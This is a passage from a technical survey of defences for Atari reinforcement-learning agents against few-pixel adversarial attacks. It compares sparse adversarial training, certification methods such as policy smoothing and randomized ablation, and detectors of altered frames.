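Three agents trained at 15/255 did only slightly better at that strength, with returns of 1,115, 1,555 and 0. Measured by L2 norm, ten flipped pixels fall near the middle column, where both defences have almost entirely failed. CAR-DQN may stay robust to larger changes. Li and colleagues trained it against small dense changes and found that it stayed robust to larger dense changes in BankHeist and RoadRunner, where SA-DQN trained with PGD did not. This result does not show that robustness carries over to changes in a few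 pixels.

### Classifiers trained on one budget and attacked on another

Zhong and Liu made the comparison that is missing for agents. They collected CIFAR-10 classifiers trained against different budgets and attacked them all with Sparse-AutoAttack, their combination of gradient attacks and random search. The table gives the percentage of test images each group still classified correctly:

| Trained against | No attack | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
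|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity changes up to 8/255 (four classifiers) | 84.6–92.4 | 22.6–25.0 | 11.3–13.0 | 5.3–6.7 |
| L2 changes up to 0.5 (four) | 89.8–95.2 | 30.6–43.8 | 13.8–25.5 | 4.9–14.1 |
| L1 changes up to 12 (two) | 76.2–80.7 | 43.2–45.9 | 28.0–29.0 | 16.8–16.9 |
| Few-pixel changes from Sparse-PGD, best version | 89.8–90.3 | 71.6 | 63.7 | 61.7 |

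Neither the L-infinity nor the L2 budget allows a pixel to go from black to white, so all the protection in those rows carries over from training on dense changes. It is substantial when 10 pixels are changed, but at 20 the classifiers trained on L-infinity changes get about one image in 17 right. The L1 budget allows up to four colour pixels to go from black to white. Training with it gives the most protection of the three but leads to more mistakes on unaltered images. Zhong and Liu suggest it protects best because the L1 budget is the closest convex approximation to an L0 budget, and L1 attacks tend to change relatively few pixels.

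How much protection dense training seems to give depends heavily on the attack. Zhong and Liu also ran SparseFool, an older attack, restricted to 20 pixels. Under it, the four L-infinity classifiers appeared to get 49% to 55% of images right, compared with 17.5% for the undefended one. Results from that attack alone would suggest that dense training carries over well. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, who invented SparseFool, used it without such a limit in 2018 and found that adversarial training helped only slightly. The partial benefit that Croce and Hein found from L2 training is also consistent with the table.

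Random search beat Sparse-PGD on classifiers trained on L-infinity changes, but not on those trained on L1 or L2 changes. It is therefore especially worth running against SA-DQN and RADIAL agents, which also train on L-infinity changes.

It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to an Atari agent. Ten pixels are 1% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.14% of a frame, the same share as between one and two CIFAR-10 pixels. The protection grows as the number of pixels falls, so it might be considerable here. But the classifiers were trained with a budget of 8/255, eight times the usual one for agents, and games often depend on objects only a few pixels in size. A defender could reasonably hope that dense training helps against changes to one or two pixels, but has little reason to count on it against ten.

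### Korkmaz's tests outside the training budget

Researchers have tested defended agents on other changes that their training did not cover. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered every frame in simple ways that needed no knowledge of the agent. The impact in this table runs from 0, for no loss, to 1, for a fall to the game's minimum score:

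| Change | BankHeist: SA-DQN | RADIAL | Undefended | Pong: SA-DQN | RADIAL | Undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift by one or two pixels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotation by 1.4° (BankHeist) or 3° (Pong) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Median blur | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

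Agents whose scores barely dropped under PGD lost their entire score when the image moved by one pixel. Of these changes, the shift is the most relevant to a few-pixel attack because, on a mostly flat background, it leaves most pixels as they were and changes those at the edges of objects, often by a lot. But it probably still alters hundreds of pixels, so this result doesn't show what changing five would do.

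The poor result under a median blur in Pong is less damning than it looks, because the blur may erase the ball, and no agent could play well without seeing it. The blur replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, which removes any object smaller than five pixels.

Korkmaz goes further and argues that adversarial training makes agents less robust than ordinary training. The table doesn't show that, because nearly every value in it is close to 1, and she chose the settings to defeat the undefended agents. Her better evidence comes from varying the strength of the attack. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's brightness made an adversarially trained agent collapse but had a negligible effect on an ordinary one. If the scale is the usual 0 to 255, the low end is only about three times the training budget of 1/255. Oikarinen and colleagues found SA-DQN nearly unharmed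 by PGD at 3/255 in Pong and BankHeist, so the agents or the set-ups must have differed, or PGD failed to find a very simple attack.

An earlier paper bears more directly on concentrated changes. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, computed a change on one randomly chosen observation and added it to every observation of another episode. She compared two attacks scaled to the same L2 size. One of them, the elastic-net attack, also penalises the L1 size, so its changes are sparser. These are the impacts on undefended agents:

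| Game | Sparser change | Ordinary change | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The sparser change did at least as much harm in every game, though it could alter any number of pixels. The paper also reports that SA-DQN agents share directions of high sensitivity with undefended agents. An attacker might therefore be able to prepare a sparse change on an undefended agent and use it against a defended one.

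### Training on few-pixel changes

If training on dense changes carries over poorly, the natural remedy is to train the agent on few-pixel changes instead. This works well for classifiers, provided the attack used in training is strong enough. PGD₀, an older attack, follows the gradient and then cuts the change back to k pixels. Classifiers trained on it got only 2.4% and 4.5% of images right at 20 pixels, fewer than most classifiers trained on dense changes. One of them got 61.1% right when tested against PGD₀ itself.

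Sparse-PGD does better because it also learns which pixels to change, by adjusting a selection score for each one. During training, it takes up to 20 steps on each batch of images.

Zhong and Liu changed three of the attack's settings for training. For each batch, the attack randomly updates the values of either the selected pixels or all pixels. It waits ten steps instead of three before drawing new scores, because 20 steps leave little time for fresh starts. It may also alter more pixels than the classifier will face in the test. Six times as many worked best, so a classifier meant to withstand changes to 20 pixels trains on changes to 120.

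The simplest version, which trains only on the altered images, reached 36.2% at 20 pixels. The best version adds TRADES, a loss with two parts:

loss = error on the clean image + β × difference between the outputs on the clean and the altered image

This raised accuracy to 61.7%, and the classifier still got 89.8% of unaltered images right.

But 61.7% is probably too high. Zhong and Liu also attacked what appears to be the same classifier with two 3 × 3 patches, which cover at most 18 pixels and so fit the 20-pixel budget. This cut accuracy to 46.7%, so the search over scattered pixels had evidently missed many harmful clusters. A single 5 × 5 patch cut accuracy to 26.7%. A classifier trained on 3 × 3 patches kept 72.3% accuracy against two of them. Training and testing should therefore include some clustered pixels, particularly in games where a small cluster can look like a ball or a bullet.

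### Why a single attack step fails

Training with twenty attack steps is slow, so Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried using just one in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. Accuracy at 20 pixels fell from 36.2% to 0.0%, and from 61.7% to 31.0% with TRADES. The first result is a case of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the weak attack it trains on but remains vulnerable to stronger ones.

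One of their collapsed classifiers got 77.5% of clean images right but 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, apparently because it had learned to use the attack as a clue. In dense training, this kind of collapse happens because the one-step attack makes changes of the wrong size, and a scaled-down version of the same change can still fool the network. Scaling down didn't work here, as accuracy fell no lower than 69.1%, with the change reduced to a fifth of its size. The one-step attack was choosing the wrong pixels, and almost none matched those that Sparse-AutoAttack chose.

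Altering more pixels during training makes it more likely that some of them are the right ones, but it also made training unstable. With 120 altered pixels, a one-step classifier's accuracy on clean images fell to 32.5%.

Zhong and colleagues trace the instability to the shape of the loss. A tiny update to the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the most harmful, which makes the gradient jump. The L1 distance between two changes of 120 colour pixels can be as large as 720, compared with about 193 for two dense changes of 8/255. They also measured the distance between the training gradients from a one-step attack and a long attack. It was 15.8 when the attack could alter one pixel, and less than 0.001 for the L1, L2 and L-infinity budgets.

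### Smoothing the loss

Their remedy mainly combines soft labels with a trade-off loss. With soft labels, the network trains towards a running average of its own earlier predictions instead of towards "cat" with full certainty. Each update keeps 90% of the old average. The trade-off loss mixes the errors on clean and altered images so that the part that changes abruptly counts for less. TRADES does both, using the network's output on the clean image as the soft label for the altered one. They also added random few-pixel noise to the training images.

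| Training | Attack steps | Accuracy at 20 pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images only | 1 | 0.0 |
| With the trade-off loss | 1 | 2.6 |
| With soft labels from earlier predictions | 1 | 29.3 |
| TRADES | 1 | 31.0 |
| TRADES with those soft labels | 1 | 61.4 |
| TRADES with those soft labels and random noise | 1 | 63.0 |
| The same combination | 20 | 65.5 |

Soft labels contribute most to preventing the collapse, and the trade-off loss alone doesn't prevent it. The full one-step method took 50 minutes to train, compared with 5 hours 22 minutes for 20 steps. But its accuracy on unaltered images was 82.5%, seven points below that of 20-step TRADES without the extra smoothing. The gap between one step and 20 can also be much wider. On small pictures of traffic signs with 12 altered pixels, the two one-step versions reached 63.2% and 67.8%, while the best 20-step method reached 77.6%.

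The type of network also matters. Replacing the ResNet with a ConvNeXt, a newer design with a similar number of parameters, raised the one-step result from 63.0% to 78.6%. All of these figures come from Sparse-AutoAttack, so they may be too high for the same reason as the 61.7%.

### A proposal for a DQN

The search for direct tests also found no agent trained this way, so what follows is a proposal. The simplest route is to keep SA-DQN's penalty and change the set of observations it covers:

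Dₖ(s) = max over ŝ with at most k altered pixels per frame, and over a ≠ a*, of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ]

As before, a* is the action the network ranks first on the clean observation. For each batch from the replay buffer, Sparse-PGD searches for the ŝ that makes this difference largest. The update then adds κ · max{Dₖ(s), −c} to the Q-learning loss. The Q-learning part uses only clean observations, so outdated attacks never build up in the buffer. Ordinary interval bounds can't replace the search. Any pixel might be one of the k, so the bounds would have to let every pixel range from black to white, which allows every possible image.

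Zhang and colleagues used double DQN, which picks the next action with the current network and takes its value from an older copy. These are the passes for one batch:

| | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary double DQN update | 3 | 1 |
| 20-step attack | 20 | 20 |
| Penalty on the altered observation | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 22 |

With the attack and the penalty, each batch needs 46 passes instead of 4, or 11.5 times as many. Zhang and colleagues trained for 6 million frames. At one update every four frames, a common setting, this would add 63 million passes over 1.5 million updates. The whole run would take less than 11.5 times as long, because playing the game takes the same time as before. A one-step attack needs only 8 passes per batch but risks catastrophic overfitting.

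Stopping the attack on an observation as soon as another action overtakes a* would save some of the 20 steps and may also be necessary for stable training. Zhong and colleagues found that without such a rule, even 20-step training on altered images led to catastrophic overfitting.

Training with six times the pixel budget is harder to justify in a game. An agent meant to withstand changes to five pixels would train against changes to 30, which is more than enough to move the ball in Pong. The penalty would then push the network to choose the same action wherever the ball appears, and the network could learn to ignore the ball. A cautious developer would take a fully trained agent, start with one or two pixels, and raise the number only while the agent's return without an attack does not fall.

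DQN training also lacks the fixed labels used to train a classifier. Early in training, a* is often a bad action, and soft labels based on the network's past outputs would preserve its mistakes. Zhong and colleagues got the best results by starting the running average halfway through training, and an agent might need to start it even later.

### Would the agent still withstand dense changes?

Zhong and Liu attacked their sparse-trained classifiers with scattered pixels, rows and patches, but not with dense changes. The linear example gives a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose every input can move across its whole range in the harmful direction. An agent that withstands changes to any k inputs has a margin larger than the sum of its k largest absolute weights. With n inputs, that sum is at least k/n of the total of all absolute weights. A dense change of 1/255 shifts the score by at most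 1/255 of that total, so the agent is safe from it if k is at least n/255, which is 28 pixels for a single frame and 111 input values for a stack of four.

So a linear agent that was fully robust to 30 flipped pixels in a single frame would also withstand dense changes of 1/255, while one that was robust to only five might not. Deep networks have no such guarantee. Training also doesn't make an agent fully robust to the changes it was trained on, as was the case with the two small patches.

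A developer who needs protection against both dense and few-pixel changes could combine a penalty based on RADIAL's interval bounds for the dense changes with one based on Sparse-PGD for the few-pixel changes. The bounds add little computation to that of the 20-step attack. Each penalty might make the other less effective or lower the clean return, so the developer would have to measure robustness to both kinds of change as well as the clean return.

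## Proving that a few changed pixels cannot alter the outcome

A failed attack shows only that one search found no harmful change. A certificate is a proof that covers every change within a stated limit. Researchers can now prove that some small image classifiers withstand changes to five or six pixels. For agents that act on images, the published proofs cover dense changes or changes with a small total L2 size. They do not cover the few-pixel attacks that have ruined an agent's performance in a game.

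### One action or a whole game

An action certificate proves that no change within the budget alters the agent's choice on one observation. A return certificate proves that an episode's return stays above a stated value, either on average or with a stated probability.

If every action in a game has a certificate, the attacker can't affect the game, so the return is safe too. But if only 99% of the actions in a game of 535 decisions have one, the attacker may be able to change the other five, and after the first changed action the game reaches observations that nobody has checked. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a single step without a certificate makes this way of certifying the return useless or impractical, even if the step hardly matters, for example because the ball in Pong is moving away from the paddle.

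Zhang and colleagues measured the certification rate of SA-DQN, their method that penalises the network when a small change to the observation could alter its choice of action. This rate is the share of actions in a game that provably stay the same under any dense change of up to 1/255. The version trained with PGD had a rate of zero in all four Atari games, yet in Pong it kept its full score of 21 under attack. An agent can therefore withstand a strong test even when none of its actions can be certified. The version trained with convex relaxation is better suited to proofs, because its training uses bounds that hold for every observation within the allowed change. If those bounds keep the top action ahead of all the others, the action is certified.

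Even a perfect rate in Pong would cover only changes of 1/255 per pixel, so the proof doesn't apply to a black pixel that turns white.

CARRL, an earlier method, bounds the Q-values and picks the action with the highest guaranteed value. Kumar and colleagues note that this guarantees only the network's estimate of the return, so the actual return can still be low if the estimate is wrong.

### Trying every pixel

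For one pixel on one frame, a computer can simply try all 1.8 million or so combinations of position and grey level. If none of them changes the action, that is a proof. The table assumes a graphics processor that evaluates 100,000 frames a second:

| Pixels changed | Sets of positions | Altered frames, with all grey levels | Time for one frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,056 | 1.8 million | 18 seconds |
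| 2 | 24.9 million | 1.6 × 10¹² | 187 days |
| 4 | about 10¹⁴ | 4.4 × 10²³ | about 140 billion years |

At that speed, checking one-pixel changes in every frame of a 535-decision game takes about 2.7 hours. The result applies only to the frames of that game. Producing the same proof during play, at 15 decisions a second, would require 27 million evaluations a second.

The count also assumes that only one frame in the agent's input is changed. The SA-DQN and RADIAL agents take a single frame, so the count is complete for them. If an agent takes a stack of four frames and one pixel changes in each, the number of combinations rises to about 10²⁵.

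It is tempting to test only black and white, which takes 14,112 evaluations instead of 1.8 million. That is a good attack but not a proof, because a network's output can change at a middle grey and change back before white. Most networks are built from units that output max(0, x). Suppose the agent prefers "up" by a margin of

0.3 − 5 × [max(0, x − 0.4) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.6)],

where x is the brightness of one pixel. At black (x = 0) and at white (x = 1) the bracket is zero and the margin is 0.3. At x = 0.5 the margin is −0.2, and the agent chooses something else. A game network could well learn such a response to the grey of a ball or a bullet.

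### Ruling out many sets of pixels at once

Programs called verifiers replace the network with a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the true margin between the top label and a rival, so they don't have to check every altered image separately. As with the linear score earlier, the worst change to k pixels lowers this function by the sum of the k largest drops that single pixels can cause. Because the function is linear, each pixel's largest drop occurs at one end of its range, and the verifier needs to check only the two ends. If the function stays positive after the worst change, that rival cannot overtake the top label, whichever k pixels change and whatever grey levels they take.

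For larger k, this bound is usually too loose to prove anything, so verifiers split the problem. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) presents CoVerD, a verifier that chooses blocks of pixels so that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one block. For example, with four pixels A, B, C and D, the blocks ABC, ABD and BCD contain all six possible pairs. If the network is safe when every pixel in a block may change, it is also safe when only some of them change.

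*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a second way to split the problem, which fixes the position of one changed pixel at a time and leaves the rest free. The program first samples some subproblems to estimate which plan will finish soonest, then uses that plan. If a set of exactly k pixels still has not been proved safe, an exact solver either proves it safe or finds a harmful change.

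FocusBranch was tested on 13 classifiers, mostly with 28 × 28 images of digits and clothes, leaving out images with a known successful attack. With a time limit of 30 minutes per image for nearly all the networks, it proved 99.8% of the remaining cases safe for three pixels, 98.8% for four, 86.6% for five and 57% for six. The strongest earlier verifier proved about half of the five-pixel cases safe. A case without a proof may still be safe, since the program may have run out of time.

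Training a network against few-pixel changes with certified bounds can make proofs easier. At six pixels, FocusBranch verified 22% of cases for one of the digit classifiers before this training and 48% after it. A developer could try the same training with an agent, using the difference between Q-values as the margin.

The problem is much larger for Atari, though. A frame has nine times as many pixels as a digit image and about 60,000 times as many sets of five pixels. The usual Atari network has roughly 21,600 hidden units, while most of the tested classifiers have fewer than 5,000. On the one much larger classifier, with 34,688 units, Deng and colleagues tested changes to only three pixels, and successful proofs took an average of 13 minutes each on a server with four high-end graphics processors. At that rate, checking all 535 decisions in one game would take about five days, before allowing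 for the bigger image.

### Adding noise to certify the return

Policy smoothing takes a different route. It accepts that the attacker will change some actions and puts a limit on the damage to the whole episode. The agent adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, both in training and in play. The developer then plays many games without an attack and estimates p, the probability that the agent reaches some target score. Kumar and colleagues prove that under attack this probability is still at least

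Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. B is the attacker's budget, which limits the L2 norm of all the changes in the episode taken together. The attacker may spread the changes evenly across the episode or concentrate them in the moments that matter.

Suppose an agent wins 99% of its games. It is guaranteed to win at least 91% under an attack budget of σ, 63% under 2σ, and 25% under 3σ. For games with many possible scores, the developer applies the formula to each threshold and combines the results into a bound on the average return.

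This formula already existed for single images, but its proof doesn't carry over to games. For one image, the noisy clean input and the noisy altered input follow two bell curves of the same shape, a fixed distance apart. In a game, the attacker can watch the agent. If the agent moves up after the first frame, the attacker learns something about the noise in that frame and can choose the next change accordingly. The altered inputs therefore no longer follow a shifted bell curve.

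The new proof has two main steps. The first shows that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random. The second shows that no adaptive attacker can push the guarantee lower than one who spends the whole budget on a single input value in the first frame. That attacker produces a shifted bell curve, so the old formula still holds. Kumar and colleagues also construct a one-step game in which the agent does exactly as badly as the formula allows, so nobody can improve the bound without assuming something about the game or the agent.

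The tests used two Atari games with 84 × 84 frames and two simple control tasks. The attacker could change each frame only once, when it arrived, and the change stayed in the frame stack. In a version of Pong that ends after the first point, usually within about 100 steps, the smoothed agent's guaranteed performance was better than an undefended agent's measured performance under attack.

The guarantee became useless in a full game of Pong. The formula allows for a game in which one early change ruins everything that follows, whereas losing a point in Pong barely affects the next one. A longer game also gives the attacker more frames to alter, so a realistic attack budget grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the amount of noise the agent can tolerate doesn't.

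Kumar and colleagues used versions of the games that sometimes repeat the previous action at random. This randomness matters to anyone repeating the experiments, because without it an agent could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen. Changed pixels would then have no effect on the agent, but that would not show that the defence works.

### What an L2 budget means in pixels

When brightness is scaled from 0 to 1, a change of n input values by their full range has an L2 norm of √n. The attack that ruined the Breakout agent changed one pixel in about six frames, which gives √6, or about 2.45. Changing four pixels in each of 535 frames gives √2,140, or about 46.

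The formula shows how much noise it would take to cover these attacks. Kumar and colleagues estimated p from 10,000 games. Even an agent that won all of them could claim a p of only about 0.9997 at 95% confidence, and Φ⁻¹(0.9997) is 3.43. Their test can therefore guarantee a winning chance of one half only for budgets up to 3.43σ:

| Attack, at full range | L2 size over the episode | Smallest σ that guarantees a 50% chance of winning |
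|---|---|---|
| One pixel in one frame | 1 | 0.29 |
| One pixel in each of six frames | 2.45 | 0.71 |
| Four pixels in each of 535 frames | 46.3 | 13.5 |

Noise with σ = 0.71 shifts each pixel by an average of more than half the distance from black to white, which would hide a ball a few pixels wide. With σ = 0.1, the guarantee holds only up to a budget of 0.34, which is enough to change one pixel by about a third of its range once per game. Policy smoothing provides a guarantee against small changes spread over many pixels, but it is of almost no use against few-pixel attacks.

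Classifiers show the same weakness. In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) converted an L2 certificate into a limit on the number of changed pixels and tested it on ImageNet photographs. With five pixels changed, the converted certificate guaranteed that the right label stayed among the top three for 9.0% of images. A method designed for pixel counts guaranteed this for 69.2%.

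### Hiding most of the frame

Levine and Feizi (2019) present randomized ablation in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. The method keeps a small random selection of an image's pixels, hides the rest and has the network label what remains. It repeats this with many random selections and outputs the label with the most votes. An attacker who changes only a few pixels can affect only the votes whose selections include at least one of them, no matter how much those pixels change.

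If the image has d pixels, each vote keeps e of them and the attacker changes k, the share of votes that can change is at most

Δ = 1 − C(d − k, e) / C(d, e),

where C(n, e) is the number of ways to choose e pixels from n. If the top label's share minus Δ is still above one half, the attacker can't change the winner.

Suppose that d = 7,056 and e = 500 for one Atari frame, and that 90% of the votes choose the same action. With six changed pixels, Δ is 0.36, so that action keeps at least 54% of the votes and the outcome cannot change. With seven, Δ is 0.40 and the action's share could fall just below one half.

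The network's input must distinguish hidden pixels from black ones. Levine and Feizi therefore encode each pixel as two numbers, its brightness s and 1 − s. Black is (0, 1), white is (1, 0) and a hidden pixel is (0, 0).

On 28 × 28 digits, they kept 45 of the 784 pixels. The vote was right about 97% of the time, and for more than half of the images they could guarantee that changing any eight pixels would not alter it. On ImageNet, the median guarantee was 16 pixels. Their attacks on the digit classifier had to change a median of 31 pixels to mislead it, so the classifier can probably withstand much larger changes than the proof covers. Jia and colleagues later showed that this guarantee is the best possible for the top label if nothing is known about the network that casts the votes.

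Another version, by Hammoudeh and Lowd, needs no random sampling. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) describes the method as dividing the pixels into separate groups and giving each group one vote, so a changed pixel can affect only one vote. If 80 of 100 groups vote "up" and 15 vote "stay", an attacker must change at least 33 pixels to stop "up" from winning outright.

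### Losing the ball

A digit is still recognisable from 6% of its pixels because its strokes cover a good part of the image. A game may depend on a ball that covers four pixels, and random ablation hides the ball for the same reason that it hides the attacker's changes. This table assumes that the top action always gets 90% of the votes:

| Pixels kept | Changed pixels the vote withstands | Chance that any of the ball's four pixels is kept |
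|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 46% |
| 500 | 6 | 25% |
| 200 | 17 | 11% |

With 500 pixels kept, three quarters of the votes come from frames in which the ball is not visible. If most of those votes are for the same default action, that action wins wherever the ball is. The agent can then have a high certified pixel count for a bad action, so the count means little without the clean return.

Part of this problem affects every few-pixel certificate, including exact ones. If an attacker can move the ball in Pong by changing ten pixels, a certificate for ten pixels proves that the agent would act the same with the ball in either place. A good agent can't have such a certificate when the ball's position determines the right move, so the number of pixels that can be certified is likely to drop when the choice of move matters most.

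The frame stack reduces the count further. If each vote keeps the same positions in all four frames, an attacker who changes a different pixel in each frame uses four of the six changes. Changing two per frame would take eight, more than the guarantee covers. Each estimate of the vote shares also has a small chance of error, and these chances add up over 535 decisions. To be 95% sure that the guarantee holds for a whole game, the developer needs about 99.99% confidence in each certificate.

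A literature search found no study that applies randomized ablation to an agent's observations, though one may exist. The method might work better for certifying an agent's return than for certifying single actions. Suppose the agent randomly selects 500 pixels of each new frame after the attacker has altered it, and keeps that selection while the frame stays in the stack. The attacked game is identical to the clean one until the agent selects a changed pixel, however the attacker adapts. If the attacker changes one pixel in each of six frames, the chance that the agent selects any of them is 36%. An agent that reaches a target score in 90% of clean games would therefore still reach it in at least 54% of attacked games.

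This approach is worth trying because policy smoothing would need σ = 0.71 for a comparable guarantee. But the agent would have to play well while seeing about 7% of each frame. To judge the direction of a four-pixel ball, it needs to see part of the ball in at least two of the four frames, which would happen only 27% of the time. A network with a longer memory might cope better. No such design would help against an attack that changes four pixels in every frame, since the agent would almost certainly see a changed pixel early in the game.

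### When "L0" means actions

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) improved on policy smoothing's bounds by using the whole distribution of returns from the noisy games. The method measures how far an attack within the budget could shift the distribution of what happens in a game, then solves an optimisation problem to find the lowest average return that such a shift allows. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and the Atari game Freeway, it guaranteed higher average returns than Kumar's method for the same L2 budget, especially at large budgets. The advantage shrank as the noise increased.

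ReCePS also has an L0 certificate, but it covers changes to the agent's actions, not pixels. ReCePS makes the agent occasionally take a random wrong action, in both training and play, and the certificate bounds the average return if an attacker alters a limited number of the agent's actions.

A certificate for a limited number of changed actions could still be useful against few-pixel attacks if the attacker can alter only a few frames. Six altered frames can affect at most 24 decisions, so in principle a certificate for 24 changed actions would cover that attack however many pixels it alters. But the certificate must allow for the worst possible action at each of those decisions. In Breakout, where five misses end the game, the score it could guarantee would be very low.

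Mu and colleagues also certify L1 budgets on observations, but their printed formula appears to contain an error. When the attacker changes nothing, it gives a distance of 0.32 between the clean and attacked distributions instead of zero. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) derives 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, which gives zero. The derivation uses the fact that a change's L2 size is never larger than its L1 size. Changing one pixel by its full range in each of six frames has an L1 size of 6 and an L2 size of 2.45, so a defender gets a better guarantee by using the L2 size directly.

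The main aim of Li, Panda and Xiang is to certify something other than the average return. An operator may prefer an agent that always scores 10 to one that scores 0 or 20 with equal chance. The three researchers use the measure

(1/β) × log(average of exp(β × return)), with β below zero,

which penalises variation. With β = −0.1, the steady agent is worth 10 and the erratic one about 5.7.

They also found that training with this measure usually raised the certified return, even when they certified the plain average. In one test, agents decided when to repair a machine that was wearing out. Cautious agents repaired it earlier, so a wrong reading of its condition was less likely to change the decision. Too much caution lowered the certified return, because the agents paid for unnecessary repairs.

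These bounds cover Lp budgets with p of at least 1, so they don't apply to a limit on the number of changed pixels. They also assume that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar's proof supports that assumption for L2 budgets with Gaussian noise, but a different kind of noise, such as random ablation, would need a separate proof. The tests used the machine, CartPole and a simulated spacecraft landing, where the agent reads at most a handful of numbers, so they don't show whether a cautious agent would also be easier to certify when it acts on images.

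## Detecting altered frames and repairing them

A developer who can't retrain an agent can still check each observation before the agent acts on it. A detector flags observations that look altered, and a repair method tries to restore the originals. Most of these defences don't change the agent's network, so a developer can add them to an existing agent.

Two rates describe a detector's performance: the share of altered observations it flags and the share of clean observations it flags (the false-alarm rate). The studies below used dense attacks or changes to the whole image, and none limited the number of changed pixels, so the effect of a few-pixel attack on each method has to be inferred from how the method works.

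### Predicting the next frame

A game is fairly predictable from one frame to the next. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a second network to predict the current frame from earlier frames and actions. The agent's policy computes action probabilities for both the received frame and the predicted one. The detector adds up the absolute differences between these probabilities and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. When that happens, the agent acts on the predicted frame instead.

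The tests of visual foresight used DQN agents on five Atari games. The attacker didn't know about the defence and used FGSM, a repeated version of it and the Carlini-Wagner attack, all with an L-infinity limit of 0.003, which is less than 1/255. When half of the time steps were attacked, visual foresight did better than three detectors borrowed from image classification. The results are given as curves of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall (the share of attacks caught), with no single detection or false-alarm rate.

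Tekgul and Marchal later rebuilt the method and tried it on Pong with ε = 0.01. The agent kept its full score of 21 against FGSM, but scored between −21.0 and 0.7 against four attacks that add one fixed mask to many frames. This is probably because the mask was also in the earlier frames, so the prediction included it too. In Freeway, the defence lowered the agent's score from 34 to 32 when there was no attack.

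Because the detector compares actions instead of pixels, a change to one pixel can set it off as easily as a change to all of them. The one-pixel attack by Qu and colleagues picks moments when the agent strongly prefers one action. If that action has a probability of 0.97, its probability must fall to 0.5 or less before another action can overtake it, which shifts the total by at least 0.94 out of a possible 2. A DQN is harder to protect in this way. If its Q-values are 2.1 for one action and 2.0 for three others, as in the earlier example, swapping the values of the top action and another shifts the total by only about 0.05, which an imperfect prediction could easily cause.

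The predicted frame also has to contain the ball. Lin and colleagues measured prediction quality by mean squared error and found that detection in Pong improved as the error fell. But leaving a four-pixel ball out of an 84 × 84 frame adds less than 0.0006 to that error, so a low error doesn't guarantee that the prediction shows the ball. An attacker who keeps the same pixel bright for several frames might also get that pixel into the prediction, as the fixed masks may have done.

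### Watching the actions

Tekgul and Marchal propose a detector that uses only the order of the agent's actions, not the image. It records 12 clean games and estimates how likely each action is to follow another. It then uses another 24 clean games to measure how much these probabilities normally vary, and sets its alarm threshold from that. During play, the detector estimates the same probabilities for the current game and measures how far they are from the learned ones using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions. It raises an alarm when the divergence is high enough over a window of usually 200 steps.

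They tested it on three games, three kinds of agent and five dense attacks with ε = 0.01, using ten episodes per setting. In Pong, it caught every attacked game without a false alarm. In Freeway, it did so in 12 of 15 combinations of agent and attack, and caught 50% to 80% of attacked games in the other three. It did worse in Breakout. For the DQN agent, 70% of alarms were correct under four of the attacks, but under the fifth, only 20% were correct and the detector caught 20% of attacked games. These are rates per game, so they aren't comparable with rates per frame. The team chose the detector's settings to get the best scores, so it may do worse against a new attack.

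The detector skips the first 400 steps in Pong and the first 60 in Breakout because the statistics are unstable at the start of a game. An attacked game of Breakout can end in 112 steps, so the detector may skip more than half of it.

The detector also works only when an attack causes many wrong actions. In Freeway, it missed the attack in games where only 20% to 30% of the actions were changed. The one-pixel attack that ruined the DQN's score in Breakout can affect at most 4.5% of decisions, so this detector would probably miss it. Tekgul and Marchal note that attacking less often would avoid detection but make the attack less effective. That argument is reasonable for Pong but not for Breakout, where a few mistakes can end the game.

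### The curvature test

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, test how the agent's confidence changes around each observation. Let J(s) be minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives its top action on observation s. J is close to 0 when the agent is confident and larger when it isn't. The test takes a small step

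η = ε · sign(∇J) / ‖∇J‖₂

and compares the new value of J with what the gradient predicted:

L(s) = J(s + η) − [ J(s) + ∇J · η ].

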